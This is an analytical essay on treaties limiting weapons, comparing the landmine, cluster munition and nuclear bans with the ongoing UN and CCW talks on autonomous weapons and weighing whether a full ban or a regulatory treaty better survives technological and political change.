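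2. **A core group set a public deadline.** In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited the states meeting in Ottawa to come back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. In February 2007, 46 of the 49 states at a meeting in Oslo agreed to finish a treaty by the end of 2008.
3. **The core group prepared a draft.** Austria wrote the first text on landmines, and governments revised it over several meetings. By the final conference, most of the bargaining was over.
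4. **Participants had to accept the aim first.** Only states that had endorsed a declaration supporting the treaty could take full part in the final conference. Others could watch.
5. **The rules allowed voting.** If consensus failed, two-thirds of the participants could adopt the text. Neither conference had to vote on its treaty, but everyone knew that a lone objector could not stop it.
6. **Any states could bring the treaty into force.** The landmine treaty needed 40 ratifications and the cluster munition treaty 30, and neither depended on a particular country.

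The UN General Assembly convened the negotiations for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and no state had a veto.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | October 1996 | February 2007 | December 2016 |
| Time from launch to agreed text | 11 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| Time from launch to entry into force | 29 months | 41 months | 49 months |
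| States that signed when it opened | 122 | 94 | About 50 |
| Membership | 162 by 2017 | About 110 | More than 70 |

Political scientist Jennifer Erickson attributes the landmine treaty's success partly to its timing. She argues in *Changing History?* that the end of the Cold War left governments unsure what threatened them and who would lead, which gave small states and campaigners room to set the agenda. Sweden had wanted prohibitions in the 1970s but could not win enough support against the superpowers. Campaigners in the 1990s also had much better evidence of harm to civilians, and they recruited retired officers to argue that the mines were unreliable and of little strategic value.

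The United States wanted exceptions to the landmine ban, including one for the Korean peninsula, and the organisers refused. The cluster munition treaty, negotiated a decade later, was less strict. It allows its members to fight alongside states that still use the weapon. Its definition also leaves out some munitions with fewer than ten bomblets, provided that each bomblet can detect and attack a single target and can destroy itself if it fails. One of these is the Franco-Swedish BONUS artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that search the ground below for vehicles. It is an autonomous weapon under the definition used here. States exempted such weapons from a humanitarian ban because they thought them more precise, and some of those states would probably want to keep the weapons under a new treaty too.

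### Do these treaties influence states that stay out?

The landmine treaty has the best record. More than 50 states once produced anti-personnel mines, and only about a dozen still did two decades after the treaty. Legal trade in them almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. The United States never joined, but it barely used such mines after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 it promised to follow the treaty's main rules everywhere except Korea. Erickson writes that many powerful states outside the treaty have generally complied with it. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower uses the landmine treaty to argue that a treaty can change the standards by which others judge even the states that reject it.

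It is hard to know how much of this change the treaty caused. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before any country signed the treaty. Revulsion at the mines may have led to both that decision and the treaty. Casualties also fell because wars ended and teams cleared minefields, although the treaty helped to fund the clearance by committing its members to it.

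The bans on mines and cluster munitions have influenced non-members least in major wars. India and Pakistan, both non-members, laid mines along their border in 2001 and 2002. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine, although Ukraine was a party to the mine ban. The pattern is similar for cluster munitions. The last American manufacturer announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, but in 2023 the United States sent large numbers from its stocks to Ukraine. Britain, Canada and Spain, all parties to the cluster munition ban, restated their opposition, but the United States faced no noticeable consequences.

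The nuclear ban treaty tests the idea on a weapon that its owners consider vital. It entered into force in 2021, and its first review conference was due in November 2026, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution*. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. The Stockholm institute estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 in 2025. Supporters point to subtler effects. Some pension funds have sold their shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. In June 2022 the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats, and five months later the leaders of the G20, which includes six nuclear-armed states, called such threats "inadmissible". But Russia's threats over Ukraine had alarmed many governments by then, so the G20 might have used similar words without the treaty.

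The evidence suggests that a treaty among willing states can make outsiders give up a weapon they were already half inclined to drop, mostly in peacetime. No such treaty has made a state give up a weapon it thought it needed to survive.

### Many members or strict rules

A treaty can require a lot from a few states or a little from many. *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, 1996) measures a treaty's depth by how far its members depart from what they would have done without it. States easily comply with a shallow treaty because it requires only what they had already planned to do, so high compliance can be misleading evidence of cooperation.

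The earlier comparison between a consensus text and a stricter treaty left out any influence on states that don't join, which this example includes. Suppose that without an agreement, states would use autonomous weapons to carry out 1,000 strikes on people a year, 900 by military powers that would reject a strict treaty and 100 by everyone else. A weak text that every state joins might prevent 15% of all the strikes. A full ban would prevent all strikes by its members, but it would affect strikes by the military powers only through stigma.

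| | Strikes prevented among willing states | Strikes prevented among the powers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak text, all states join | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Full ban, no influence on the powers | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Full ban, powers cut their strikes by 5% | 100 | 45 | 145 |
| Full ban, powers cut their strikes by 10% | 100 | 90 | 190 |

The ban does better if it makes the powers cut their strikes by more than about 5.6%. Its supporters therefore need to believe only that stigma will have a modest effect on the American and Russian armed forces. However, the states that most want a ban may be those that planned to use the weapon least. If they would have carried out only 20 strikes, the ban would need to cut the powers' strikes by about 13%. A ban could also do harm if a member that gave up its drones became easier to attack.

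States can sometimes avoid choosing between broad membership and strict limits. Michael Gilligan, in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), showed that the trade-off comes from requiring every member to accept the same limits. Most states accept the full ban on landmines, while the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan are parties to the weaker 1996 protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A stand-alone treaty on autonomous weapons could exist alongside whatever the CCW's experts produce in 2028.

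### What the General Assembly votes show

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually confirms the result in December. The figures below give votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main request | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report on governments' views | For |
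| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Talks in New York, open to all states | For |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | That the CCW's experts finish their text "with a view to future negotiation" | Against |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Due in December | That the CCW move to negotiations | Against |

Small changes in the vote totals mean little. According to a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, the total rose between the committee and the full Assembly in 2024 because five more states, including Botswana and Grenada, recorded a yes. It matters more that support did not fall as the text became more demanding. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called that year's version "a modest approach" because it did not ask for negotiations. The 2026 version did, and seven more states voted for it than in 2025.

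The United States changed its vote from yes to no in 2025. The change of president is a better explanation than the resolution's stronger wording, which mentioned future negotiation for the first time, because the American vote on the separate resolution on military AI also changed that year, and that resolution only set up an exchange of views. If so, a later administration could change the vote back. Russia has voted against every time, so its position depends less on who governs in Washington or on how mild the text is.

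The 163 votes overstate how many states would negotiate a treaty, because support shrinks as the commitment becomes more concrete.

- 163 states voted for a resolution that does not bind them.
- 130 have expressed support for a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).
- About 100 backed binding rules on a short timetable at the November conference, as Khaama Press reported.
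- More than 70 had said by September that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year earlier, 42 had.
- Seven put their names to the proposal for negotiations in 2027.

The groups are not strictly comparable, since only 128 states belong to the CCW and many governments support a proposal without sponsoring it. But 70 states would be enough to start a treaty among willing states, since the Oslo process began with 46.

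### The seven-state proposal and the case for leaving the CCW

The plan by Austria, Brazil and five other states for a new CCW protocol would have spread 25 days of negotiation over three sessions in 2027, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti. The schedule was tight but not unreasonable. The final conference on landmines lasted less than three weeks and the one on cluster munitions less than two. Both followed months of preparation, but the CCW's experts have been preparing since 2017. The main obstacle was that Russia or any other party could have blocked the protocol at the end.

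The seven also look like a core group for a process outside the CCW. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand helped lead the Oslo process, and Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico helped lead the nuclear ban negotiations. The seven have three ways to move negotiations out of the CCW.

A supporting state could host a conference, as Canada and Norway did, and it could begin in 2027. The General Assembly could convene negotiations, as it did for the nuclear ban, but its 2026 resolution addresses the CCW. Its next regular chance to pass a resolution with a different mandate comes in late 2027, which would put the talks in 2028. Or supporters could wait for the CCW to finish a draft and, if one state vetoes it, take the draft to the Assembly. The Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty a few weeks after India blocked it in a consensus forum in 1996, and the Arms Trade Treaty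 within days of Iran, North Korea and Syria blocking it in March 2013.

One reason to negotiate outside the CCW is that any party can veto a decision there. Another is that more states can take part. Antena 3 reported that negotiators in Geneva shut out several states that do not belong to the CCW, and that the Egyptian delegation shouted at the conference's president in protest on the last day. At least two dozen non-members were among the 96 states at the New York talks in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Talks outside the CCW can also cover policing and human rights, which fall outside its focus on the laws of war. Non-members could also attend a conference called under Article 8 of the CCW. Stop Killer Robots counts 66 CCW parties among the states ready to negotiate, one more than the majority needed to call such a conference, but adopting a protocol there would still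 require consensus.

A rival process might also push the CCW to act, but the resulting treaty can make it harder for its members and other CCW states to agree. In November 2007, nine months after the Oslo process began, the CCW's parties started work on cluster munitions, which they had refused to do the year before. They abandoned their draft agreement four years later, partly because many members of the ban produced by the Oslo process thought the draft would legitimise the weapons again.

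The case for staying in the UN talks is strongest for the next two years. Negotiators told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the November compromise was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work. Governments that want the major powers in the talks, such as France and Germany, can now say that a process already exists. Antena 3 lists Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the makers of AI weapons that prefer a non-binding agreement. Their absence from a new treaty would do more harm than absences from the landmine treaty did, because AI weapons are still spreading and these countries are likely suppliers. Small foreign ministries would also struggle to staff two sets of talks. The campaign will soon lose its best-known advocate, Guterres, who leaves office at the end of 2026, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)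 noted.

States can draft definitions and find a host while the experts meet, without waiting for this argument to end. Much of that work would also be useful inside the CCW. The Red Cross left the choice of forum open after the conference, saying that states "must find a way to deliver" on the 163 votes, Anews reported.

### Arguments for a treaty, and the best replies

Supporters of a new treaty say that only law gives soldiers, manufacturers and courts a fixed rule, while the wording of a norm can weaken until it permits anything. This argument is good when applied to the states that join. The best reply is that a treaty does not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons it covers, and that its members can leave, as several European states have left the landmine treaty.

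They also say that states must act before the weapons become common. But prevention has rarely worked. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, points out that governments banned most weapons only after wars had shown the harm, with the blinding laser protocol a major exception. It also found that all six treaties it studied followed earlier, weaker agreements. The chemical weapons negotiations alone took about 25 years. On that record, a weak CCW text could be a normal first step, but it could equally lead to a long wait while armies build their tactics around the drones.

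Many supporters of a new treaty see the issue as a moral one. According to Fakti, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, says that no machine should have the power to decide whether a person lives or dies. An opponent can answer that landmines and artillery shells also kill people whom no one individually chose. A supporter can accept the comparison with landmines, since most states have banned them. Artillery is harder, because its crews often do not see the people they hit, and almost nobody proposes to ban it.

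### Arguments against a treaty, and the best replies

The history of landmines is the best argument against the Russian and US position that existing law is enough. Indiscriminate attacks were already illegal in the 1980s, yet armies kept laying mines that killed farmers for decades after the fighting ended. A ban on a specific weapon is easier to obey and teach than a general duty to take care.

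Opponents also argue that autonomous weapons may be more precise, so a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. This is an argument against a full ban, but a much weaker one against the two-tier approach that most supporters now favour. The cluster munition treaty shows that negotiators can exempt weapons they consider more accurate, though manufacturers may then all design their weapons to qualify for the exemption.

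A government with a hostile neighbour has a stronger objection, which is that it would give up a useful weapon while its enemy kept it. A possible answer comes from the 1925 Geneva Protocol on gas, which many states joined with a reservation that it would stop binding them towards any enemy that broke it. A similar clause on autonomous drones would reduce the disadvantage of being the only side to hold back. But members would keep stockpiles of the weapons, and each side might accuse the other of having used them first.

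The comparison above suggests that a treaty without the military powers would still be worthwhile if outsiders changed their behaviour even a little. Such a treaty could also forbid its members to sell the weapons or their specialised parts, which might slow the weapons' spread to armed groups and small armies. But there would be few exports to stop if middle-sized manufacturers such as Turkey and South Korea stayed out along with the great powers.

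### When the United States and China could agree on a binding limit

A treaty among willing states can do little about AI in nuclear command because the states concerned would not join. The obvious alternative is a treaty between the United States and China, but its prospects are poor at present. In Geneva the American delegation mentioned the talks between Trump and Xi on human control, Antena 3 reported, but Washington still resisted a binding treaty. China abstained on the October resolution.

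The limit would have to be one that neither side gains much by breaking. A rule that only people may order a nuclear launch comes closest. Another candidate is a set of rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near the other side's forces. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, about seven months after formal talks began, and did not need inspectors. The United States and China have had a non-binding memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air since 2014. Adding uncrewed vehicles to it, and then making it binding, would be a smaller step than a new treaty.

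Both governments would have to put the limit in writing, which they have not done with the understanding Bessent described. They would also need a channel that stays open during their other disputes. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. If the new dialogue and the military memorandum last through the next similar dispute, a binding agreement will look more realistic.

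Negotiations on a new treaty should begin when neither side expects to win the race soon. The Soviet Union entered the missile talks in 1969, when it had almost caught up with the United States in numbers. China is unlikely to sign a limit that keeps it behind, and American leaders who think they are about to pull ahead have little reason to sign one. A limit on conduct is easier to agree on than a limit on capability because it does not fix either side's rank.

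The American constitution is another obstacle, because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The last major nuclear arms treaty, New START, passed by 71 votes to 26 in 2010. A president can instead sign an executive agreement, which can also bind the country in international law, but the next president may find it easier to abandon than a treaty.

A frightening accident might bring these conditions about faster than diplomacy would. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow within eight months. But an accident could also make both governments more hostile, so officials would do well to have a short draft text ready before one happens.

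### Signs that a treaty exists only on paper

Critics will call a treaty limited to willing states empty from the first day, but its early years should show whether they are right.

- **Members give nothing up.** Parties to the landmine treaty destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. If no party to a treaty on autonomous weapons cancels a purchase, changes a design or withdraws a system, it probably asked for nothing new.
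- **Outsiders carry on exactly as before.** Exports, orders and military doctrine are better evidence than speeches. After five or six years without any change, the stigma is probably not working.
- **The definition excludes whatever members want to buy.** Armies may start describing new drones as "supervised" or "semi-autonomous" without changing how the drones work.
- **Members stop reporting.** The landmine treaty requires a report every year, and in some recent years only about half of its parties filed one. This did not make the ban meaningless, because independent researchers also track mines. Nobody could easily do the same for software.
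- **Members excuse their friends.** Criticism that stops at an ally's border does little to make a weapon disreputable.
- **The treaty never enters into force.** The nuclear test ban requires ratification by 44 named states, and it is still waiting after 30 years. It is also a warning against relying on this sign alone, since only North Korea has openly carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998.

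An early check on compliance with an autonomous weapons treaty would be to ask each member's defence ministry which of its current systems the treaty covers. A ministry that cannot answer has probably not begun to comply.

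## Full ban or regulatory treaty: which better survives disruption

A treaty that its members obey at first can still fail later as weapons and threats change. States negotiating rules on autonomous weapons can ban them, limit them, or ban some and limit others. They have to choose without knowing how the weapons or their neighbours will change over the next twenty years.

### Shocks from technology and from politics

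*Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI?* (Maas, 2019) describes two ways new military AI can disrupt existing law. The disruption is direct when a new capability does not fit the law's categories, and indirect when it fits them but changes the risks or what states want.

Direct disruption is much older than AI. In 1899 several powers agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres released chlorine from thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry it over the enemy's trenches. Because they fired no projectiles, the attack did not breach the wording of the agreement, though it went against its aim.

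Indirect disruption could happen, for example, if jamming improved enough to make remotely piloted drones useless. A ban on autonomous drones would still cover the weapons its drafters had in mind, but every army would have a much stronger reason to break it.

Maas warned that rules only about human control over autonomous weapons could miss other military uses of AI. The definition that the CCW's experts agreed on in September 2026 probably already leaves out one such use, decision-support systems. In a summary of his dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, he writes that AI's constant development will keep putting pressure on older treaties to adapt, and that it will often be unclear when states need a new treaty.

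His typology is about technology, but politics can also make a rule harder to keep. Anti-personnel mines worked in much the same way in 2025 as in 1997, but by 2025 Finland's neighbour Russia had invaded Ukraine. In the earlier payoff tables, a dangerous neighbour lowers S, the payoff for holding back alone.

### What each design has in its favour

A full ban is easy to explain, teach and monitor. If a member's soldiers lay a single anti-personnel mine, the member has broken the Ottawa landmine treaty, however long the mine would have stayed live. A ban also stigmatizes the weapon itself, which gives companies and banks a reason to avoid it.

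A regulatory treaty lets armies keep some use of the weapon, so they have less reason to leave when a threat grows. It can attract military powers that would reject a ban, and members can adjust its limits later. But countries first have to agree on what to measure. In *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, Ford (2021), who had recently been the most senior American arms control official, describes how the League of Nations tried to limit air forces in 1926 and 1927. Delegates argued over whether to count engine horsepower, the weight aircraft could lift or the number of airmen, and each country favoured the measure that hurt its own air force least. Ford also recounts how naval talks failed in 1927, when Britain and the United States could not agree on how large a gun a small cruiser could carry.

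A simple model shows why neither design is clearly sturdier. Suppose a weapon is worth V to an army. A rule takes away a share r of that value, so r is 1 for a full ban. Breaking or leaving the rule costs H in lost reputation and retaliation. A government has reason to keep the rule as long as

r × V ≤ H.

| | r | H | The rule holds until V reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Regulatory treaty | 0.3 | 2 | 6.7 |

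The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real trade-off. The regulatory treaty requires its members to give up much less than the ban does, yet it breaks at almost the same point because few people get angry when a state breaches a technical limit. The ban lasts longer only if its H is more than 1/r times the treaty's, or about 3.3 times here. A political shock can raise V, as when a nearby country is invaded, or lower H, as when other states break the rule first and get away with it. The model leaves out what each rule achieves while it lasts, and the ban achieves more.

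Just Security's guest post *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* argues that a ban reflects a technological "snapshot in time" and so freezes old assumptions. The Ottawa treaty was a response to mines that stay live for decades, but it also forbids newer ones that switch themselves off. An American bomb called the CBU-89 scatters such mines and can close an airfield temporarily. An army barred from using it might have to blow up the runway, leaving it unusable for relief flights after the war. Soldiers are also forbidden to use tear gas to drive an enemy out of a trench, but in 1991 American tanks fitted with ploughs lawfully buried Iraqi soldiers alive in their trenches. The post concludes that the law should judge a weapon's effects and stop singling out technologies.

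An effects-based rule relies on each commander's judgement, which a ban is meant to avoid. Troops who see gas drifting towards them cannot quickly tell whether it is tear gas or something lethal, and they may reply with something lethal. A rule without exceptions prevents that mistake.

### Landmines: the Ottawa ban and the CCW protocol

The Ottawa treaty, which states negotiated outside the CCW, went 26 years without losing a member. Then Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, which reports the findings of the research group Landmine Monitor, confirms that these were the first withdrawals.

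All five states gave Russia as their reason for leaving the treaty. *Какие страны вышли из конвенции по противопехотным минам. Инфографика*, from the Russian business outlet RBC, quotes Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, as saying that Finland faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with Russia, which had never joined the treaty, and that Finns had seen how Russia fought. He promised not to use the mines in peacetime. By October Finland was planning to acquire a million of them, according to *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026). It had destroyed about as many to comply with the treaty.

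Ukraine could not lawfully leave the Ottawa Convention because it was already at war. Withdrawal normally takes effect six months after notice, but a state at war when the six months end must stay in until the war is over, as UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* explains. Ukraine's parliament therefore voted in July 2025 to suspend the treaty. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine has meanwhile been using new mines, including some it 3D-prints and drops from drones, Boursorama reported.

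The mine ban has survived as a treaty. It still has 162 parties because Tonga and the Marshall Islands joined in 2025 and Lebanon in 2026. But it lost members where armies were most likely to use mines again. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, objected that states undermine humanitarian law if they obey it in peacetime and drop it when they feel threatened.

The regulatory treaty in this pair is the CCW's amended landmine protocol of 1996. All five states that left the Ottawa treaty joined the protocol between 1998 and 2003, and it still binds them because it is a separate agreement. At least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Soldiers may also lay mines that stay live for longer, but only in fields that they fence, mark and guard.

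No state is known to have left the protocol over the war in Ukraine, and it kept its members partly because it required less of them. However, at least one member, Russia, has ignored it on a huge scale. Landmine Monitor describes the contamination of Ukraine as the result of the largest use of mines in decades.

Casualty figures are not yet useful for comparing the two treaties. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest number since 2020, but about half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the Ottawa treaty.

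### Missiles: the INF Treaty and New START

The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres had no end date, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each choose which to keep.

New technology directly challenged the INF Treaty when the United States developed armed drones. Russia complained that an armed drone fits the treaty's definition of a banned missile because it takes off from the ground, flies like a cruise missile and can travel more than 500 kilometres. The United States replied that a drone, unlike a missile, returns. The dispute did not end the treaty, but it shows that a definition can cover a weapon its drafters did not foresee.

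The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended for political reasons. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia later gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres, just under the limit, so even a ban had led to a dispute over a threshold. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, could build these missiles without limit. The United States left on 2 August 2019 and tested a missile of the banned class 16 days later. Ford blames Russia's deployments for the collapse. He also notes that Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers in 1927 partly because both were worried about a third country, Japan.

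New START handled new technology a little better. A joint commission could discuss whether a new kind of weapon belonged under the treaty. In 2019 Russia showed American inspectors its Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres at very high speed, and counted it under the limits because it flew on a missile the treaty already covered. But the treaty did not cover Status-6, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Ford complained in 2021 that Russia was building strategic systems outside any agreement.

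In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, blaming American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two sides had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

New START's limits outlasted the INF Treaty's ban by six and a half years, and Russia still claimed to respect those limits after it had stopped the inspections. But this is only one pair of treaties, and New START may have lasted longer because it let each side keep the forces it valued most. The INF Treaty also achieved more while it worked, since it rid Europe of the missiles it banned for about a quarter of a century.

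### Bullets and bombs

In the 1860s armies began to acquire bullets that exploded inside the body. In 1868, at Russia's invitation, 19 states agreed in St Petersburg not to use explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams in wars against each other. Britain insisted on the last condition, which left it free to use such projectiles in its colonies.

New technology soon fell outside the wording when Britain began to make "dum-dum" bullets, which expanded in the body without exploding and caused similar wounds. The British government pointed out that they were not explosive, but found it harder to claim that they respected the spirit of the declaration. Other states banned expanding bullets at the Hague peace conference of 1899, some perhaps mainly to deprive Britain of a useful weapon. Britain gave way in 1907 because of the damage to its reputation, and the ban has lasted ever since. But it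 does not cover some modern rifle bullets that tumble or break up in the body and cause severe wounds without expanding, and Sweden failed to get a new ban on such ammunition in the 1970s.

The 1899 conference also banned dropping explosives from balloons. Delegates disliked such bombing partly because balloons were inaccurate. They expected more accurate airships soon, so they limited the ban to five years. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress in flying and did not want a general renewal. Britain had refused the original ban but now supported an extension because it feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy. Few states ratified the renewed ban. An aircraft first dropped bombs in November 1911, during Italy's war against the Ottoman Empire, and by 1918 every major power had bombed its enemies' cities.

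The delegates of 1907 also made a more durable change, extending the rule against attacking undefended towns to attacks "by whatever means". The rule applied to aircraft without amendment and is still law. But it protected few towns, because belligerents could argue that a town with soldiers or weapons factories was not undefended.

| Rule | Design | Shock | Response | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
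| Ottawa landmine treaty, 1997 | Full ban | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Five members left and Ukraine claimed to suspend it | 162 parties, few of them on Russia's western border |
| CCW landmine protocol, 1996 | Regulation | The same invasion | No known exits, but Russia mined Ukraine extensively | The text and its members, including the five |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ban on one class | Alleged Russian cheating and China's missiles | The United States left in 2019 | No legal limit |
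| New START, 2010 | Numerical limits | War in Ukraine and new kinds of weapon | Russia suspended it in 2023 | The limits, more or less, until 2026 |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Full ban | Bullets that wound in other ways | No new ban | The original ban |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Five-year ban | Aircraft | No general renewal | The 1907 wording on undefended towns |

In these cases, how well a rule coped with new technology depended more on its wording than on whether it was a ban. The phrase "by whatever means" stayed useful far longer than a rule about balloons. Whether a rule was a ban or a limit mattered more when politics changed. Limits kept their members longer, but partly because they demanded less.

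### Do failed early rules help later ones?

Some international relations scholars draw a more hopeful lesson from this history. They studied three attempts to regulate a weapon before armies had used it widely: the ban on explosive bullets, the early rules on aerial bombing and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. They accept that lawmakers at that stage cannot predict how a weapon will develop and that campaigners have no victims to point to. But they argue for judging an early rule both by whether it worked and by whether later lawmakers built on it.

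On the second test, even the rules on bombing did some good. When France bombed German factories in 1915, it justified the raid by saying that the factories made poison gas, which suggests that it felt it needed an excuse. No government adopted the new rules that jurists drafted in 1923, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China, and in 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in a case about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1977 states agreed on detailed rules to protect civilians from air attack. If these scholars are right, a failure to ban autonomous weapons now would not be final, because later negotiators could use the work on definitions and human control.

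Three cases are a small sample, though, and the scholars chose them from the few that exist. Two of the three rules worked fairly well from the start, so only the bombing rules really test whether failure is useful. Their successor came 78 years later, and in the meantime bombers killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. After two world wars, states might well have written the 1977 rules even if nobody had ever tried to ban bombs from balloons. The second test is also hard to fail, because historians can nearly always find some connection between an old rule and a newer one.

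The history of other weapons shows that a weak early rule can be useful later, but not that it usually is. The 1899 declaration on gas projectiles failed in 1915, but the gas ban of 1925 and the much stricter Chemical Weapons Convention followed. Nothing has replaced the 1972 limits on missile defences. The battleship limits of 1922 led to further naval treaties in 1930 and 1936, but Japan walked out of the 1936 talks and the limits did not outlast the Second World War.

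In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute criticises what he calls a "ban or bust" debate. He and a colleague recently found that governments are weighing many options, including different levels of restriction and whether to cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm. Some want to change the rules all at once because they fear that a modest agreement would rule out a better one. Others would accept guidance or a political declaration as one step in a longer process. The history of landmines supports the second group, since a weak protocol in 1996 did not prevent a full ban a year later. But campaigners achieved that ban because they refused to be satisfied with the protocol.

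### Clauses that help a rule last

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, shows how to write a ban that can survive new inventions. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the type and amount fit that purpose. The treaty's lists of chemicals only determine what members must declare and what inspectors check.

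The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals can easily fall behind, but its ban also covers chemicals that are not listed. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent that was illegal to use but not on the lists. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then proposed adding agents of this kind. Russia objected and made its own proposal, and in November 2019 the members adopted revised versions of both by consensus, changing the lists for the first time. Nine months later, attackers poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar agent that was still not listed.

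The procedure for changing the lists is also useful because a single country can delay an update but cannot prevent it. A change that the treaty's executive council recommends takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. If one does, the full conference decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote.

A ban based on purpose would be harder to apply to autonomous weapons than to chemical weapons. The amount of a chemical often indicates its purpose, because no ordinary factory needs tonnes of nerve agent. Software has no comparable quantity to check, and a program that finds vehicles could find people after someone changed its target profile.

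Negotiators can also avoid naming a technology. The 1925 ban on gas covered "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", which closed the loophole Germany had exploited at Ypres. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that humanitarian law already works this way because its test is whether an army can use a weapon lawfully, whatever the weapon is made of. On this view, controls based on computing power could miss AI that armies use as a weapon while burdening harmless systems. The paper also aims to protect American competitiveness, which is a second reason to oppose such controls, but its point about definitions does not depend on that aim.

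Some researchers prefer a narrower definition. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that current frameworks do not distinguish weapons that use modern AI from older autonomous weapons. It proposes a behaviour-based definition for the newer weapons because they may escalate a conflict unexpectedly, perform badly in unfamiliar places and weaken human oversight. This would focus attention on new dangers, but what counts as modern AI will soon change. The CCW experts' definition should last longer because it depends on what a system does without an operator. But it also covers many weapons that armies already accept, such as air defence systems. States will ask for exemptions, and any that describe a particular technology can become outdated.

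Regular review meetings are an old idea. The parties to the 1868 declaration agreed to consult again when science improved their armies' weapons. The Ottawa treaty and the CCW both hold review conferences. How well a review works depends on its procedure, as the CCW's deadlock over an agenda showed in November 2026.

A framework convention is designed to be revised. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) considers this model for AI and describes a two-step process in which states typically agree first on general duties and procedures, then add protocols with detailed rules. The CCW works this way, and its recent history shows that states can support the general duties but refuse to add protocols. The first treaty should therefore set the number of votes needed to adopt a protocol.

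Expiry dates make governments more willing to accept a rule when they are unsure about a technology, as in 1899, but they also force a decision on a fixed day, whatever the politics at the time. A rule with an 80% chance of renewal each time has only about a 33% chance of surviving five renewals (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was safer, with a single initial term of 25 years. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, when relations between the great powers were unusually good. For military AI, it would be better to let the detailed limits expire than the whole treaty. Negotiators could also specify that old limits continue until members agree on new ones, so that a deadlock would leave the old limits in force.

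Withdrawal terms are the hardest to get right. A longer notice period gives other members time to react and a new government time to change its mind. The INF Treaty and the Ottawa treaty required six months, but the Washington Naval Treaty required two years.

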